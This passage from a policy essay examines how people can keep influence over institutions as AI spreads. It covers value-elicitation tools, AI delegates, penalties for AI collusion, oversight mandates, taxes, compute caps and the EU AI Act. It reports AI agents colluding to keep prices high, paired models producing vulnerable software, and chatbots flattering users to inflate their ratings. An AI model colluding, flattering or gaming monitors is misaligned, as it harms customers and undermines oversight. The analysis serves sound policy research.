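Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. Their judgements form a network, the moral graph, which can produce a different winner than a vote would. If 40 people favour value A, 35 favour B and 25 favour C, A would win a vote. But if 30 of A's supporters and 25 of B's agree that C is wiser than their own choice, 80 of the 100 people support C.

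In the trial, 89 per cent of participants agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it measures acceptance of the method rather than whether the method leads to better decisions. The method did not include using the winning values to write ChatGPT's replies.

The interviews may also set disagreements aside without resolving them. Someone can want the girl to talk to a mentor and still believe that abortion is wrong. This may not matter for a chatbot, since people on both sides could accept the same reply, but a parliament would still have to decide whether abortion should be legal.

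### Consulting large numbers of people

Opinion polls reach many people but ask narrow questions, while focus groups collect detailed views from only a few. Language models can analyse long answers from thousands of people. *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) explains how the tool Talk to the City does this. A language model reads the responses and produces a list of topics and subtopics. It then extracts the main claims from each response, files them under those topics and merges equivalent claims. The report lists the topics with the most claims first and links each claim to the words it came from.

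Sorting by the number of claims could favour people who talk a lot. If ten participants each make six different points about parking, and 50 participants each make one point about a hospital closure, parking would rank higher. Organisers could avoid this by counting people instead of claims.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used the tool to study public opinion on same-sex marriage and, in late 2023, to analyse transcripts of AI workshops, where it found topics that were not on the programme. Silent Cry, an activist group in Michigan, used it to combine interviews with people who had been in prison. However, Turan and McKenzie were assessing their own institute's product, and the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) still classed it as an early test version after eight months of pilots.

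Summaries can misrepresent people in ways that are hard to notice. Turan and McKenzie warn that a model trained to avoid offensive language may tone down offensive opinions, which would give officials a false picture of what the public thinks. They suggest asking participants to confirm that the summary reflects their views, and comparing the model's summary with a quick one written by people.

AI can also help people find a position they share. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might support, then revised them after the members criticised them. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human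 mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were not professionals, so a skilled one might have done better, but few public debates have enough skilled mediators for groups of five.

It is harder to show that such tools change what governments do. Turan and McKenzie credit Remesh, an online consultation tool, with helping to bring about a ceasefire in Libya in 2020 within a week of deliberation. But the front line had barely moved for months, which gave both sides other reasons to stop fighting. In the United States, POPVOX Foundation's *Departure Dialogues* gathered the views of 50 federal employees who left the government in 2025 and used AI to find patterns in their answers. It then reported to Congress on how laws hinder public programmes. Institutions can learn from consultation what people want, but it gives them little new reason to provide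 it. Congress can ignore the report, just as senior Dutch officials ignored case managers' warnings about childcare benefits.

### AI delegates that bargain for people

People might have more influence if an AI delegate could bargain for them. Most customers accept a large company's terms because negotiating would take too long and losing one customer would barely affect the company. Edelman and colleagues propose AI "market intermediaries" that would negotiate for thousands of customers together and pay companies according to how much their products improve customers' lives.

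Suppose a company can design a chatbot in two ways. One version encourages people to see their friends, and each user talks to it for 30 minutes a day and gets 8 units of benefit. The other keeps each user talking for 90 minutes a day and provides 3 units. If the company earns 1 cent a minute from advertising, it makes 30 cents per user each day from the better version and 90 cents from the worse one. If an intermediary instead pays it 10 cents per unit of benefit, it makes 80 cents from the better version and 30 cents from the worse one.

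But the intermediary has to measure the benefit. If the worse chatbot flatters users into reporting 9 units, it earns 90 cents and the company will choose it again. This is a realistic danger, because users in the study by Sharma and colleagues gave unusually good ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement. Edelman and colleagues list measurement and resistance to manipulation among the unsolved problems.

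Trials with ordinary AI delegates have exposed more basic weaknesses. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents tended to take the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, had language models haggle as buyers and sellers. Stronger models got better deals, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms.

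Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but strong delegates could still outperform weak ones. If a landlord can afford a better AI delegate than a tenant can, using delegates could widen the gap between them. Collective bargaining would help, since thousands of tenants could share the cost of a good delegate.

Delegates could also represent people in politics by predicting what those people would approve. Edelman and colleagues criticise existing versions for extending people's past preferences to new questions, even though people may change their minds and cannot hold the delegate to account. In a meeting that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs transcribed, Turan acknowledged that letting AI estimate which proposals would win the most agreement compromises human input. Turan thought some experiments might still be acceptable where there would otherwise be no human input.

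### Who decides the objective

Choosing an objective for an institution requires taking sides on some questions. Edelman and colleagues try to stay neutral by restricting the form of values but not their content. But their method filters out slogans and ideological loyalties, and a person whose religious rule fails the test may reasonably feel that the designers have already decided against them. The designers also choose who takes part, what the interviewer asks and how the network of judgements determines the winner.

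Voting rules matter at least as much as the AI. The Mina Foundation, a cryptocurrency organisation, used Talk to the City to help its members choose how to govern it, but members' influence depended on how many tokens they owned. If one member owns 1,000 tokens and 900 others own one each, the first can outvote everyone else, even if the AI summarises all 901 opinions perfectly.

The people who run an institution usually decide whether to consult anyone and what to do with the answers. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark could commission an excellent public consultation on polarisation and still leave the recommendation system unchanged. Better ways to express values therefore help most where people already have some power over the outcome, through votes, contracts or courts, and want to use it well.

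### When rivals have worse objectives

A firm that cares about others can still lose to one that does not, as in the two-firm game. Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI agents could avoid such losses by committing to shared values and cooperating with agents that have done the same.

In the game, this would work if no firm could fake a commitment. Suppose firms meet in random pairs. Committed firms keep oversight when they meet a firm they believe is also committed, and drop it otherwise. Uncommitted firms always drop it. Committed firms would then earn 5 from each other and 3 from everyone else, while uncommitted firms would always earn 3, so committed firms would do better even if there were only a few of them.

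Uncommitted firms can reverse this by passing as committed, because one that succeeds earns 7 and leaves its partner with 1. If half of all firms are committed, they earn more than uncommitted firms only if they mistake fewer than one in three uncommitted firms for committed ones. If a tenth are committed, the limit falls to one in eleven. Accurate checks on what an AI agent will do therefore matter most at the start, when few firms have committed.

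Cooperation among firms can also hurt everyone else, as it did when the GPT-4 agents cooperated to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Edelman and colleagues want AI negotiators to check whether an agreement is justifiable to each party and to the institutions that enforce it. Customers and neighbours outside the negotiation would still depend on those institutions to object.

States face the same pressure. Edelman and colleagues warn that countries that rely on humans to regulate AI could struggle to compete. They suggest using AI agents as democratic representatives. These agents would apply the public's recorded values to new situations and give reasons that people could check afterwards. For example, if a company's AI planned a project that would displace thousands of people, the public's agents could negotiate limits before the company got its permits.

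Letting AI agents regulate projects might protect people from decisions that move too fast for them, but it would also hand part of democratic government to AI because competitors had done something similar. Edelman and colleagues leave open how such agents could stay legitimate when they work too quickly for people to oversee. One compromise would let the agents delay or restrict projects but not approve them, and require elected representatives to confirm each decision within a month. Wrongly blocking a project would then delay the company by a few weeks, whereas wrongly approving one could make people lose their homes before anyone had reviewed the decision.

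## Changing the rules under which firms and states compete

In the two-firm game, each firm earns 2 more by dropping human oversight, whatever the other firm does. Shared values might lead firms to keep oversight anyway, but a government can also change the payoffs, for example by charging 3 to any firm that drops it.

| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps oversight** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
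| **Firm A drops oversight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If its rival keeps oversight, a firm now earns 5 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it. If the rival drops oversight, the firm earns 1 by keeping it and 0 by dropping it. Both firms therefore keep oversight and earn 5 each instead of 3, and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 2 would work if the government always caught firms that dropped oversight. If inspectors caught only half of them, the charge would have to exceed 4.

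The remedy fails if Firm A can move to a country without the charge and keep its customers. A then drops oversight and earns 7. B, which stays, earns 1 if it keeps oversight and 0 if it drops it, so it is worse off than before the charge. If B moves too, both firms drop oversight and earn 3 each, as they did originally, but the country has lost two employers.

A government can make moving abroad less attractive by charging firms according to where they sell. If A made half its sales in the country and paid half the charge, it would still earn 5.5 by dropping oversight, more than the 5 it would earn by keeping it. The charge would work only if A made more than two-thirds of its sales there. The United States or the European Union could probably enforce such a rule on many firms on its own, but a small country could not.

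### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether penalties change what AI agents do. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. They could not talk to each other, but they could collude by specialising in different products, leaving customers with one main seller of each. The experiment paired three models with themselves and with each other, for 90 runs under each of three sets of rules.

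| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% | $79,829 |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% | $76,711 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Under the third set of rules, a simple program watched the market for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could recover good standing by competing again. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the penalties did not work by threat alone.

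The result is good evidence that enforcement can succeed where an instruction fails, but it probably overstates how much competition improved. The program looked for specialisation and market concentration, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion. Firms that each made a little less of both products could have kept prices high without raising their scores. Profits fell, but partly because the firms paid fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and they tested only markets with two firms.

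### Requiring people to decide

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that would require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in some fields, and restrict its ownership of assets or access to markets. Such laws would keep people in place who could refuse an order or notice a mistake. They would also preserve some demand for human work.

Lawmakers can most easily justify requiring human oversight where decisions are rare and the stakes are enormous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites US legislation introduced in 2023 to require it for decisions on nuclear strategy. The requirement is harder to justify for everyday decisions. A bank employee who approves 400 loans in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the law required ten minutes, the bank would need more than eight times as many staff, so it would have a strong reason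 to move the work abroad or treat the review as a formality.

The main weakness of an oversight mandate is that a firm can comply by paying people to click "approve". A better rule would require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors, though these tests would add to the cost.

Limits on ownership address the risk that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. A ban would disrupt little today, because no major legal system lets an AI system own property in its own name. But it would be easy to evade, because a person could own a company's shares on paper and let the AI make every decision, including how to spend the dividends.

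### Taxing AI income and sharing ownership

In the earlier example of a simple economy, AI cut wages from 60 to 30 and left owners with 120. A 25 per cent tax on the owners would raise 30, enough to restore workers' incomes to 60. If workers instead owned a quarter of the capital, they would receive the same 30 as dividends. Ownership would give them more power than the tax, because a government can withhold a payment more easily than it can take away shares, and shareholders can vote on how a company is run.

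Alaska has tried something between the two. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. But residents cannot sell or vote a share of the fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

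A tax on AI income also needs a definition of AI income. If an airline uses AI to set fares, schedule crews and answer customers, nobody can say exactly how much of its profit came from AI. Taxing all profits avoids this problem but does less to discourage firms from replacing people. Kulveit and colleagues would use some of the revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors, which would directly counter the incentive to replace people.

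O'Neill and colleagues argue that redistributing income is not enough, because large differences in wealth would still mean large differences in power. They propose forming worker cooperatives, turning the main AI laboratories into non-profits, or developing AI through an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They also prefer a job guarantee to a basic income, which they fear would leave people without a sense of purpose. A guaranteed job might also preserve more influence, since teachers and carers can strike, but a strike would give them influence only if the government needed their work.

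Broad ownership looks more durable than taxes and payments, if people acquire it while they still earn wages. Even then, a quarter of the votes would not be enough to control a company. Shareholders who follow AI advice on every vote may also have little influence in practice.

### Capping energy and computing power

A resource cap limits total use and lets the price rise until demand falls to that limit. In the earlier rebound example, a chip that halved the energy per task raised total energy use by 50 per cent. A cap at the original level would have let people at most double their requests. A tax on energy would also discourage use, but by an uncertain amount. O'Neill and colleagues suggest limits on data centres' energy use or "compute budgets", which would ration computing power.

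Some of the best evidence comes from the EU's carbon market, which has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer et al., 2024) compared French manufacturers covered by the market with similar firms outside it. The covered firms cut their emissions by 14 to 16 per cent, with no detectable loss of business and no sign that they had shifted production elsewhere. However, many of them received free permits, which gave them less reason to leave. Companies can also site a new data centre more freely than they can move an old steelworks.

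A cap on energy would do much less to protect people's influence. If the energy needed for a given AI task keeps falling tenfold each year, data centres under a fixed cap could do 100 times as much work after two years. An AI system can also run a ministry on a tiny fraction of the world's electricity. A cap could also favour the rich. If it covered all electricity and permits went to the highest bidder, AI companies might outbid households, so the law would have to reserve a share for basic needs.

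### Agreements between countries

All these measures work better if many countries adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least say. At a 2025 workshop, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called coordination the classic answer to destructive races. But it was "not at all clear" that it would happen and succeed, according to the notes in Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025).

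Past agreements show that countries can solve such problems when they are better off joining than staying out. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave outsiders a reason to join. Manufacturers also had affordable substitutes. There is no such substitute for AI, and a country that limits AI may fear losing a war as well as some trade.

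Tax policy is a closer parallel. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits. If a company paid less in one country, other countries could collect the difference, so it would gain little by moving its profits there. But after the United States threatened retaliation, the participating countries agreed in January 2026 to exempt American companies from the main provisions. Any serious agreement on AI would also need the United States to accept it.

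Governments must also be able to check that others comply. Inspectors can find large data centres, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of power. They would struggle to tell whether officials in another country's finance ministry were making decisions or just signing what an AI system had written. A treaty on computing power would therefore be easier to enforce than one on human oversight, even though oversight is closer to what people want to protect.

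### Helping AI agents cooperate

Researchers in cooperative AI study how agents with different goals can reach outcomes that benefit all of them. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of agents fail. The agents may fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal (miscoordination), fail to cooperate because their goals differ (conflict), or cooperate when people do not want them to (collusion). Aligning each agent with its user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests conflict.

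*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. Six language models, told to maximise their own points, played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma like the two-firm game. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0 means everyone behaved selfishly and 100 means everyone cooperated.

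| Arrangement | Gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One game, no special rules | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's recent record | 32% |
| Changing partners, with a fuller record that includes past partners | 23% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what each agent does | 80% |

A contract can have the same effect as the government's charge. Suppose the two firms agree that any firm that drops oversight pays the other 3. If B keeps oversight, A earns 5 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops oversight, A earns 4 by keeping it, including B's payment, and 3 by dropping it. Both firms therefore keep oversight without a government setting the charge. But somebody still has to enforce the contract, and two shops could use a similar contract to punish price cuts.

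Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Without special rules, the gain fell to 2 per cent. With repeated games, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 99 per cent. This matters for Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour selfish AI, because every agent in these games was told to be selfish, and the rules determined whether selfish agents did better by cooperating. But the games were far simpler than a real market, and nobody outside them could get hurt.

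Safety tests on one model at a time can also miss what models do in combination. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a study by Erik Jones and colleagues in which two models used together produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, compared with under 3 per cent for either model alone. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups, giving them identities that others can check, and building ways to undo their actions. Identities would help a harmed customer find out which agents took part, and the ability to undo actions would give people time to correct a mistake.

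### Separate markets for AI agents

Circuit breakers halt trading after trouble starts. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how to keep trouble among AI agents from spreading to the human economy. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets where agents trade with one another, and use "permeability" to mean how closely it is connected to the human economy. They expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone designs a different one.

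One option is a separate currency for AI agents. For example, if two people's AI assistants tried to book the same hotel room, one could give it up in return for credits, then spend them later on something its user cared about more. Regulators could control how quickly anyone exchanged credits for ordinary money. If agents held credits worth $1 billion and could convert only 1 per cent a day, no more than $10 million could move between credits and ordinary money on the first day of a panic.

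Such a limit would slow financial contagion, but it would not stop every harm. If a hospital ordered its medicines through agents and their market froze, patients would suffer even if no credits left the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, and they point out that no single party controls permeability. A firm that connects its agents directly to ordinary markets may gain customers, while everyone shares the added risk. The design therefore needs the same kind of enforcement as the charge on dropping oversight.

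They also suggest auctions to share resources fairly among agents, which would work only if the rules stopped rich users from bringing more money.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Financial regulators use "systemic risk" for dangers that spread through connections between firms, such as many banks holding the same bad loans. The EU's AI Act uses the term more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on areas such as health, safety or society as a whole, and be able to spread widely through products built on the models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

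The definition therefore covers harm to a whole society, but only if a very capable model causes it. If 500 petrol stations used small pricing programs that learned to keep prices high, drivers across a country would overpay, yet none of the programs would come near the threshold. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category, so officials may have some room to interpret it, but they could hardly stretch it to cover those programs.

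The EU's code of practice asks providers of the most capable models to test them for a tendency to collude or miscoordinate. But its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the providers of those models, not to AI systems, and tests of one model cannot show what will happen when it interacts with other companies' agents.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems with high-risk uses. Their providers must manage risks, allow for human oversight and analyse how their systems interact with others. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines that treat linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Nugteren welcomes this but notes that it does not cover agents under separate control. Many ordinary agents fall outside the high-risk rules, and together they may create risks that no provider has a duty to assess.

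Investigators would also struggle to work out what went wrong. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised draft reporting guidelines for assuming that each incident has one cause and involves one AI system. In research that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5 per cent of the time, and the step that caused the failure 14.2 per cent. Courts could still hold several companies jointly liable, as Hammond and colleagues suggest, but a victim would first have to show who was involved and who had failed to take reasonable care.

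Other laws fill some of these gaps. Financial regulators can supervise trading programs, and competition authorities can pursue cartels, though they may not be able to act against petrol stations that collude without an agreement.

### Temporary limits or ordinary regulation

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more a restriction costs, the more firms and countries gain by evading it. In the two-firm game, a charge of 3 deters a firm from dropping oversight because doing so gains it only 2. If better AI raised that gain to 4, the charge would no longer be enough. Legislators would have to keep raising it, despite growing pressure from lobbyists. Kulveit and colleagues still think such limits could give people time to strengthen democratic institutions and work out how to guide an economy that no longer needs their labour. They admit that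 nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for doing this.

Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think governments should rely mainly on adaptation and ordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They would therefore make society more resilient to many possible harms instead of imposing drastic limits to prevent one uncertain catastrophe.

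This approach has advantages. A medicines regulator already knows which mistakes kill patients and can apply the same standard whether a person or a machine makes them. Rules for a single industry are also easier to correct than a worldwide cap, and they let people keep more of AI's benefits. The payroll data so far also fit gradual adjustment better than a collapse.

But AI's abilities have improved very quickly since 2025, so the case for adaptation now depends mainly on AI being adopted slowly. It also assumes that voters and workers will still be able to demand new rules when they need them. Ordinary regulation is well suited to harms that people can see and reverse, such as faulty prescriptions and unstable markets, but it is a weaker defence against a gradual loss of bargaining power.

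Governments could combine the two approaches by regulating each industry as usual and also passing stricter limits that take effect only if certain warning signs appear. For example, a sharp fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages could automatically trigger payments by companies into a publicly owned investment fund. Legislators would probably find it easier to agree on such a rule now, before they know which companies would have to pay the most.
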